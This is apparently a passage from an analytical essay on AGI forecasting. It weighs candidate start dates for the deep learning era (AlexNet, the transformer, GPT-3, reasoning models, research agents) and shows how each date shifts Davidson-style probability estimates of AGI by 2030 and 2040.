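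Networks without attention compress everything they have read into a summary of fixed size, so they have difficulty copying or recalling details from far back, as *Priming* (2026) notes. Developers increasingly combine attention with recurrence. The largest version of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, has 397 billion parameters. Only 15 of its 60 layers that pass information between words use full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The rest use a form of recurrence.

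Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of transformers and hybrids in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in an existing 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones and trained the result in nearly the same way. The hybrid matched the transformer's accuracy on MMLU with 49% less training data, and its error on web text with 35% less. In smaller experiments, the scaling exponents of transformers and hybrids were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrid's advantage looks like a moderate gain in efficiency. The team projects that transformers with 1 to 70 billion parameters would need 1.3 to 1.9 times as much data to match hybrids of the same size.

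Attention nevertheless seems hard to remove entirely. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) argues mathematically that even a vast number of extra linear-attention layers, which are related to recurrence and need less compute, add little to what a few full attention layers can do. The hybrids therefore weaken the claim that AGI research depends on the pure transformer, but do less to weaken the claim that attention was an important discovery.

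### An efficiency gain or a new regime

A more efficient architecture doesn't necessarily change the chance of success per unit of effort, so it need not begin a new regime. A gain of 7 in training efficiency gives researchers roughly what they would get from seven times as much compute. Since the compute of notable systems was doubling about every 5.7 months, the estimates above can be converted into time:

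| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Gain | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published models | 7.2 | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured, modest performance | 7.9 | 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured, better performance | 29 | 28 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2017 budgets | 77 | 3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 352 | 4 years |

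On this view, the deep learning era had already begun, and the transformer brought progress forward by one to four years. A forecaster who measures trials in training compute could count the transformer as extra compute without changing the start date.

The conversion counts operations, so it leaves out the transformer's main practical advantage, which is that it can perform many of them in parallel during training. A recurrent network that needs the same number of operations can take far longer to train because it must perform them in order. Without the transformer, companies might not have been able to spend their growing budgets on larger language models, and this is a better argument for a new regime than any of the efficiency figures. Ho and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that their estimate could be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more compute.

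But this argument assumes nobody would have found another way around the bottleneck, and Apple's method suggests there was one. Forethought adds that as budgets grow, the advantage of a design like the transformer becomes so large that even a poor implementation shows it, so researchers would probably have found the design before long. In that case, the transformer was partly a product of the growth in compute that began around 2010.

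A forecaster who starts a new regime with the transformer also has to decide whether the next architecture starts another. Most layers in the newest hybrid models are recurrent, yet few people would restart the count of failures for them. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, doesn't place a break in 2017 either. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years.

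### Were the years before 2017 uninformative?

Moving the start date from 2012 to 2017 discards five years in which nobody built AGI. To justify that, a forecaster has to argue that nobody would have built AGI in those years even if it were easy to reach with transformers.

A shortage of computing power or data can't explain most of the five years between AlexNet and the transformer. The smaller of the two 2017 translation models used 3.3 × 10^18 operations, only seven times as many as AlexNet, and the compute of notable systems grew by that much in about sixteen months. The training sentences came from a 2014 translation contest. A well-funded laboratory could probably have trained a transformer in 2014 if anyone had thought of it. The design did borrow two techniques for training deep networks that other researchers published in 2015 and 2016, but these were also new ideas rather than new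 hardware or data.

The field went about three years without an idea that it had the means to test. That delay is evidence about how long researchers take to find the ideas they need, and AGI may require more of them. A forecaster who starts counting in 2017 includes the discovery but leaves out the time spent looking for it. She could reply that no system trained one word at a time was ever going to become AGI, but neither was the 2017 translation model that trained in half a week, and her count still includes 2017 as a fair trial.

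Davidson's isolated forecaster would also have noticed nothing unusual in her bulletins on researchers, money and computation. The transformer stood out for how little compute it used, and Epoch AI's records show no lasting acceleration in training compute around 2017.

There is weak evidence that algorithmic efficiency began improving faster around the start of 2017. Ho and colleagues tested for a speed-up after each of several dates between 2016 and 2020, and found a pronounced difference only for the start of 2017. Progress was usually only marginally faster after the other dates, so they don't consider the results strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one. The isolated forecaster couldn't have used this evidence, because measuring efficiency requires knowing how well the models performed.

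## 2020: GPT-3 and scaling laws

The transformer made it practical to train much larger language models, but a company considering spending a hundred times more on one had little idea how much better it would be. Two OpenAI papers gave companies a basis for deciding whether to spend the money. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) presented formulas that predict a model's error from the resources that go into it. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a model ten times larger than almost any before it, which could perform many tasks without separate training for each. The argument for starting the deep learning era in 2020 relies on both papers.

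### How the error falls with scale

Kaplan and colleagues trained models to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in 20 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. They measured each model's error by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%.

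The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and word position. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The team also varied the shape of the network, which made little difference. For a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

Model size, data and compute mattered much more. When the other resources were plentiful, the loss L fell as a power of the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D or the training compute C:

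- L ∝ N^−0.076
- L ∝ D^−0.095
- L ∝ C^−0.050

For example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3 would improve to 2.67, and the typical probability of the correct token would rise from 5.0% to 6.9%. A hundred times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.79. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, because 1/0.050 is 20 and 2^20 is about a million. The improvement was slow but very regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

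The compute formula assumes that developers divide each budget well between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. They recommended training very large models and stopping long before the loss levelled off.

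### One model for many tasks

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is nearly 14,000 times as many as it took to train the larger translation model of 2017.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, which means putting a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. A prompt might contain several English words with their French translations, followed by another English word. The model continues the pattern by producing the French translation. Its parameters don't change, and the next prompt can set a different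 task. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into a prompt of 2,048 tokens.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports tests of GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on three of them, with no examples in the prompt and with several.

| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
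|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 68.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 44.5% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

On the two question-answering tests, the earlier systems had the advantages of fine-tuning and document lookup, while GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters alone. The LAMBADA result also countered a criticism from other researchers, who had pointed out that a recent doubling of model size improved the score by only 1.5 points and had argued that ever more hardware and data was the wrong direction.

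Some test questions appeared in GPT-3's training data because a bug had weakened the filter meant to remove them, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The overlap affected a significant minority of the LAMBADA benchmark, but Brown and colleagues estimate that it had a negligible effect on GPT-3's LAMBADA score.

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters. The loss continued to follow a power law for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the earlier experiments, with at most a slight departure. This was a real test of the scaling laws because the formulas predated GPT-3.

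### What later work corrected

OpenAI's formulas were a poor guide to dividing a compute budget between model size and training data. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

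They tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks, and beat Gopher by more than seven points on the MMLU exam.

The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. If the rule is right, OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the mistake arose because Kaplan and colleagues relied on the early part of training runs, which made large models with little training look better than they were.

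*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' correction and questioned one of their three estimation methods, along with its confidence intervals. These corrections don't cast doubt on the finding that loss falls predictably as models grow, but they do show that the laws of 2020 were a first attempt and that GPT-3 was a rather inefficient product of them.

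### The case for 2020

GPT-3 is easier to describe as an attempt at AGI than AlexNet or the first transformer. This single system could translate, answer questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic from instructions in ordinary text. People who favor 2017 as the start date have to cite a merging of research that was still years away. By 2020, that merging had produced a working general-purpose model.

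Scaling laws also changed how companies could decide what to spend. A company could now train a series of small models, fit a curve and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it, which made a training run a hundred times larger than the last less of a gamble. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop held soon after GPT-3 appeared, notes that one participant compared work at this scale to large particle accelerators, which need many specialists working on a single machine. If research had turned from many small experiments into a few planned and very expensive ones, earlier years may be a poor guide to the yearly chance of success afterwards. This argument works best when each trial is a calendar year, because trials measured in compute already include the extra spending.

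### The length of tasks that models complete

If a new regime began around 2020, one might expect progress since then to follow a single trend. The best-known record of such a trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually works several times faster.

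METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

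METR's series starts with models from 2019, and METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Projecting that rate back from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about four seconds in early 2019. The horizon has grown from seconds to a working week in under eight years, with no sign of slowing, which supports the idea that a single process has driven the growth.

The trend has become steeper, though. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in the latest data, which also comes to tenfold a year. If a change of slope marks a new regime, METR's data suggest that it began in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, rather than in 2020. METR has no measurements from before 2019, so its data can't show whether 2020 differed from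 those years.

The horizons of the newest models are also uncertain. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting possible errors in the human completion times could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

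Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean that AI has been improving at a steady rate.

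For forecasting AGI, the choice of tasks matters even more. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer, more open-ended tasks. Most of the human completion times for these are estimates. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best design came close to the required standard, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

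*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as those Google reports. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so the comparison doesn't refute METR's trend. But it means that an AI able to complete a week-long METR task is still far from able to do a week's work in an ordinary job, which is closer to what AGI requires.

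### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, which is only loosely linked to the abilities that a company planning to build AGI would want to forecast. On LAMBADA, adding examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%. The loss fell smoothly from the smallest model to GPT-3, so nobody could have predicted this reversal from the loss curve. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

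The predicted return that supposedly justifies a new regime is a reduction in prediction error, or loss. Brown and colleagues found that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size, so the link between loss and task performance isn't arbitrary. But even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out the most important number, the loss at which a model becomes AGI, if there is one.

The 2020 formulas also can't all hold indefinitely. Under Kaplan and colleagues' advice, data grows with compute (C) as C^0.27. Putting this into the data formula gives a loss that falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.095), or about C^−0.026. Under the compute formula, the loss falls faster, as C^−0.050. With enough compute, the compute formula would give a lower loss than the data formula allows, so at least one of them must fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten eventually, because no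 model can predict natural language perfectly.

### A larger version of earlier work

Much of the 2020 work had precedents. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had already found that error in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition falls as a power law. They published this in December 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's paper. The Baidu study covered more kinds of data, while Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concentrated on language and worked out how to divide a compute budget. A forecaster who starts a new regime when progress became predictable has a good reason to choose 2017, even if she gives the transformer no credit.

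GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It used the same architecture, except for a change to the pattern of attention in some layers. GPT-2 could already attempt tasks described in its prompt, but it did them badly, scoring only 4% on Natural Questions. The 2021 workshop report describes the two models as functionally similar. The growth in size also continued an existing trend. According to Brown and colleagues, the largest transformer language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in a few years, a 170-fold increase, before GPT-3 added another factor of ten.

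That continuity weakens the case for a sudden break in 2020, but a small change in method can still matter if it makes a system useful. Participants in the workshop found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and data. The rise from 4% to 29.9% on the same test turned a curiosity into something that people might use.

A 2020 start does better than a 2017 start on Davidson's test of whether the earlier failures were uninformative. The ideas behind GPT-3 were available by 2019 at the latest, and the remaining work was mostly scaling them up. GPT-3 used about 48 times as much compute as Google's translation system of September 2016. At the usual pace, with compute doubling every 5.7 months, that increase takes 32 months, so the trend would have reached GPT-3's level in May 2019. OpenAI was therefore only about a year behind the trend, and a shortage of affordable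 compute explains most of the wait for GPT-3.

But, as with 2012, the reason for excluding the years before the start date also applies to the years after it. If the models of 2018 failed to become AGI because they were too small, GPT-3 may have failed for the same reason. Training compute has since grown about 4.7-fold a year, or more than 2,000-fold in five years. A forecaster who excludes 2019 because its models were too small needs to explain why the models of 2020 were large enough for their failure to count. GPT-3's impressive test scores don't settle that, because they show how it compared with earlier models, not how close it was to AGI.

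### A start date set by compute

One way to answer is to decide in advance how much compute is enough, as Davidson does in his brain-based variant. He sets the threshold at about 10^21 operations, or two weeks of computation at 10^15 operations per second.

The start date under Davidson's rule is 2016, because AlphaGo passed the threshold in January of that year and Google's translation system passed it in September, years before GPT-3.

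Estimates of past training compute can change a great deal, so it is useful to have two systems above the threshold in the same year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, above 10^23 operations, at least 150 times the current estimate. If the figure for the 2016 version of AlphaGo were similarly inflated, the start would still be 2016 because of the translation system.

The threshold itself is less certain. If the brain performs a hundred times as many operations as Davidson assumes, the threshold rises to about 10^23. Training runs usually take about three years to grow a hundredfold, so the start date moves to around 2019. Two weeks is also a very short time for a brain to learn anything. Twenty years of computation at Davidson's rate would be 6 × 10^23 operations, twice what GPT-3 used, so by that standard the count would begin slightly after GPT-3.

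A forecaster can therefore defend a date near 2020 on compute alone if her threshold is the computation a human brain does over a childhood rather than over two weeks. She should be able to justify that threshold without mentioning GPT-3, because choosing a threshold to match a famous model has the same hindsight problem as choosing the model itself.

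## Later candidates: chatbots, reasoning models and agents, 2022 to 2026

AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3 each changed how researchers worked and led to much better results. Several developments since 2020 have done the same, so a forecaster who restarts the count at one of the earlier dates has to explain why she doesn't restart it at a later one. The obvious candidates are ChatGPT, the first reasoning models, and AI agents that help carry out AI research.

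OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-3 often needed a carefully written prompt to give a useful answer. ChatGPT's training added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If GPT-3 began a new regime because one model could do many tasks, ChatGPT could equally have begun one because people with no technical background could now use such a model by asking for what they wanted. But OpenAI had already trained InstructGPT in much the same way, and Epoch AI dates that model to January 2022.

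In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, to train them to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's models gained about 3 points between March 2023 and August 2024, then another 13 by December 2024, when the full version of o1 came out. The scaling laws of 2020 had described how models get better at predicting text as they are made larger. Developers could now also improve performance with more reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so anyone who starts the era in 2020 because of scaling laws has a similar reason to start it in 2024.

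Agents are models that do long tasks on their own, using tools such as code editors. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa, 2026). Coding is only part of research, but every economic model tried by Kwa, a researcher at METR, implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Agents could mark a new regime because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. A year of research might then become more likely to produce AGI as the agents improve, whereas Davidson's model assumes a constant chance per trial.

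### Did progress speed up in 2024?

To test for a change of pace, Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new high score on its index and compared how well their scores fit one straight line or two lines joined at a bend. It tried 5,000 positions for the bend and found the best fit at 8 April 2024. The leading score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3.1 times in the middle 90% of results.

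The estimated date is slightly too early for reasoning models. The range for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and o1-preview appeared in September 2024. This is probably because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, joined lines could only approximate the jump by starting to climb before it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested lines that didn't have to meet, among eight kinds of curve fitted to four measures of capability. It checked how well each kind predicted later scores, mainly up to six months ahead. On the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. On these measures, reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, which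 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

This is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but weaker evidence for a start date. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the scores well, and a smooth acceleration has no natural starting point. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress on the other tasks AGI requires may not have sped up as much.

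### Acceleration at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

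Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

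The public record is more ambiguous. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump in capability with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of its unreleased models rule that out. The acceleration is harder to see on messier work. Naam finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied.

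In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation of METR's finding. The 2024 acceleration at the frontier came mainly from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's public models showed no comparable change until late 2025. On this reading, each company's pace of progress roughly doubled once. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later than at OpenAI. In that case, agents didn't start a separate regime. METR's 80% estimate counts against this explanation, but METR's reasons for the estimate are redacted.

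If agents are responsible, they must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capabilities depend on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her guess to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

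Even a tenfold increase in research labour doesn't require a new start date. In one version of Davidson's model, each 1% increase in total researcher-years is a trial. Suppose a year of work would normally add 10% to the total, or about 10 trials. With ten times the labour, it would add 100%, or about 70 trials. The forecaster would expect AGI sooner because there would be more trials, but would use the same formula for each trial's chance of success. Cotra's estimate is for one company, so the effect on the whole field would be smaller.

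In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings made him expect full automation of AI research sooner. He thinks AI has increased the labour going into research, but also that progress has become easier for a given amount of effort, partly through reinforcement learning. He doesn't apply this distinction to start dates, but in his 2021 framework more labour means more trials, while easier progress suggests a higher chance of success per trial and so possibly a new regime. If most of the recent acceleration came from AI labour, he attributes only a little of it to easier progress. On that reading, the case for a new start date is stronger for reasoning models than for research agents.

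### What repeated resetting does to a forecast

With a 2024 start and only 2025 and 2026 counted as failures, Laplace's rule gives a 57% chance of AGI by 2030 and an 82% chance by 2040. Counting 2024 as a third failure lowers these to 50% and 78%. If the forecaster restarted the count again at the end of 2026 because of research agents, the chance by 2030 would rise to 80%.

A forecaster who restarts after every breakthrough also never learns from her mistakes. Imagine that she used Laplace's rule and restarted at the end of 2012, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024. After a restart, the rule gives k consecutive years without AGI a probability of 1/(k + 1). Her five counts lasted five, three, two, two and two years, so her forecasts gave the fourteen years without AGI a combined probability of

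1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/648.

A forecaster who had counted from 2012 throughout would have given a probability of 1/15 to fourteen years passing without AGI. The forecaster who kept restarting her count gave that outcome a much lower probability. Yet she begins 2027 by forecasting a one-in-four chance of AGI that year, because she has discarded twelve of those fourteen years.

The restarts make fourteen years without AGI much less probable mainly because Laplace's rule sets the first-trial probability at 1/2. If it is 1/100 instead, the probability of those fourteen years is 87% with the restarts and 88% without them. The forecast for 2027 also changes little, from 1/114 without the restarts to 1/102 with them.

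### When to restart the count

A forecaster can avoid endless resetting by choosing a rule in advance. She might restart only when researchers begin attempting something different, when the inputs to research change, or when progress changes pace. The rules favour different dates:

| Start date | What researchers attempt | Inputs | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No clear change | Yes, though closer to 2010 | Yes, in image recognition |
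| 2017 | No clear change | No lasting change | Weak evidence |
| 2020 | Arguably, one general-purpose model | No, GPT-3 roughly followed the trend | No clear evidence |
| 2024 | No, the same general aim | No break in training compute | Yes, mostly in mathematics and programming |

A rule that counts a new start only when researchers change what they are attempting gives the fewest start dates. It supports 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and perhaps 2020, when companies began concentrating on single general-purpose models. Reasoning models continued that effort, so they do not count as a new start. The rule is weak because people can describe an aim broadly enough to include everything since 1956, or narrowly enough to make each new product a new attempt.

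Of the three rules, only the one based on inputs suits Davidson's isolated forecaster. It allows 2012, or more accurately 2010, when training compute began growing much faster. It rules out 2017, 2020 and probably 2024, because compute for notable models continued on roughly the same trend. Research agents might eventually qualify if she counts their work as labour and not also as extra trials.

Judging by the rate of progress, 2024 has the best evidence of any recent date, but no common scale covers all four candidates. Epoch AI found only two models from 2019 and 2020 with enough benchmark scores for its analysis, so the analysis starts in December 2021. ImageNet errors and the capabilities index measure different things, so the size of the 2012 fall in one can't be compared with the size of the 2024 rise in the other.

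Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold in advance for the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra, it applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Cotra judges from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic designed the threshold to manage risk, but a forecaster could adopt a similar one. People could still dispute how to measure the earlier rate and how much of the increase to credit to AI.

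### New methods within a single regime

One objection to all these candidates is that a field normally changes its methods many times before reaching an ambitious goal, so no such change should restart the count. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks leading to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The essay uses the list to argue that AGI could be close even if it needs another new paradigm, but the list also makes each new method look less like a break from earlier work.

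The apparent acceleration of landmarks depends on which ones the list includes. The list leaves out convolutional networks, backpropagation and the LSTM, all of which date from the 43 years between its second and third entries. Recent changes may look more frequent partly because people remember them in more detail.

Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 strengthens this reply. He based it partly on technologies that took decades to complete, and projects that long usually go through several methods. The estimate therefore already allows for one approach failing and another replacing it. A forecaster who keeps 1/300 but restarts the count for each new method is applying an estimate drawn from whole projects to single methods.

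The reply is convincing against 2017 and 2022. It is also fairly convincing against 2024, unless the recent acceleration turns out to extend well beyond mathematics and programming. It is less convincing against 2010 or 2012, because the inputs to research changed along with the methods. A forecaster could still account for that change by measuring trials in compute and keep 1956 as the start date.

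## How much each date changes the probability of AGI by 2030 and 2040

These calculations assume that nobody builds AGI, as Davidson defines it, before the end of 2026. Anyone who thinks today's systems already meet that definition would instead record a success and stop counting.

Davidson counts 64 failures from 1956 to the end of 2020, so he doesn't treat the start year as a trial. By the same count, there will have been 70 failures since 1956 by the end of 2026, 14 since 2012, 9 since 2017 and 6 since 2020. The years from 2027 add 4 trials by the end of 2030 and 14 by the end of 2040. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, his model gives a probability of m/(N + n + m − 1) that AGI arrives within m more trials after n failures. For example, a forecaster who starts in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/50 gets 4/(50 + 14 + 4 − 1) = 4/67, or 6.0%, for AGI by the end of 2030.

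The columns for 2012, 2017 and 2020 extend Davidson's method to dates that he didn't test.

| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of | Start in 1956 | Start in 2012 | Start in 2017 | Start in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 2030 | 5% | 21% | 29% | 36% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 2040 | 16% | 48% | 58% | 67% |
| 1/10 | 2030 | 4.8% | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| 1/10 | 2040 | 15% | 38% | 44% | 48% |
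| 1/50 | 2030 | 3.3% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| 1/50 | 2040 | 11% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| 1/300 | 2030 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1/300 | 2040 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |

The start date largely determines the forecast under Laplace's rule, but hardly matters with a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's best guess. Rounded to one significant figure, the most precision he finds meaningful, every date gives 1% for 2030 and 4% for 2040. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the highest he thinks is easy to defend, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 nearly doubles the forecast, but choosing among 2012, 2017 and 2020 changes it by only a percentage point or two.

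### Why the date matters only when N is small

Only the sum of N and n matters, so moving the start date k years later has the same effect as lowering N by k. In the table, counting from 2020 at 1/10 gives 21% and 48%, the same as counting from 2012 at 1/2, because starting eight years later lowers n by 8 and going from 1/2 to 1/10 raises N by 8.

Moving the start from 1956 to 2020 lowers N by 64. If N is 300, it falls to 236 and the forecast rises by about a fifth. If N is 50, the result is negative, which means that no first-trial probability in 1956 could have produced the same forecast. When trials are calendar years counted from 1956, the forecast can't exceed about 5% for 2030 and 17% for 2040, whatever the first-trial probability. The model can give a higher forecast only with a later start date or a different unit of effort.

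Moving the start date k years later makes the median exactly k years earlier, whatever the value of N, because after n failures the model gives even odds of success within the next N + n − 1 trials. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1956 to 2020 changes the median from 2097 to 2033. With N = 300, it changes from 2395 to 2331. The shift is 64 years in both cases, but in the second the medians are so far away that the probability of AGI by 2040 barely changes.

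The same relation gives the first-trial probability a forecaster would need to match other forecasts. The latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. To get even odds by the end of 2047, a forecaster would need a first-trial probability of 1/8 if she starts in 2012, 1/13 in 2017 or 1/16 in 2020. If she starts in 1956, no first-trial probability gives even odds by then. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, which is even further from what the model gives at any first-trial probability Davidson would accept. People with short timelines are relying mostly on other evidence, whichever year they think the deep learning era began.

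### Raising the first-trial probability along with the date

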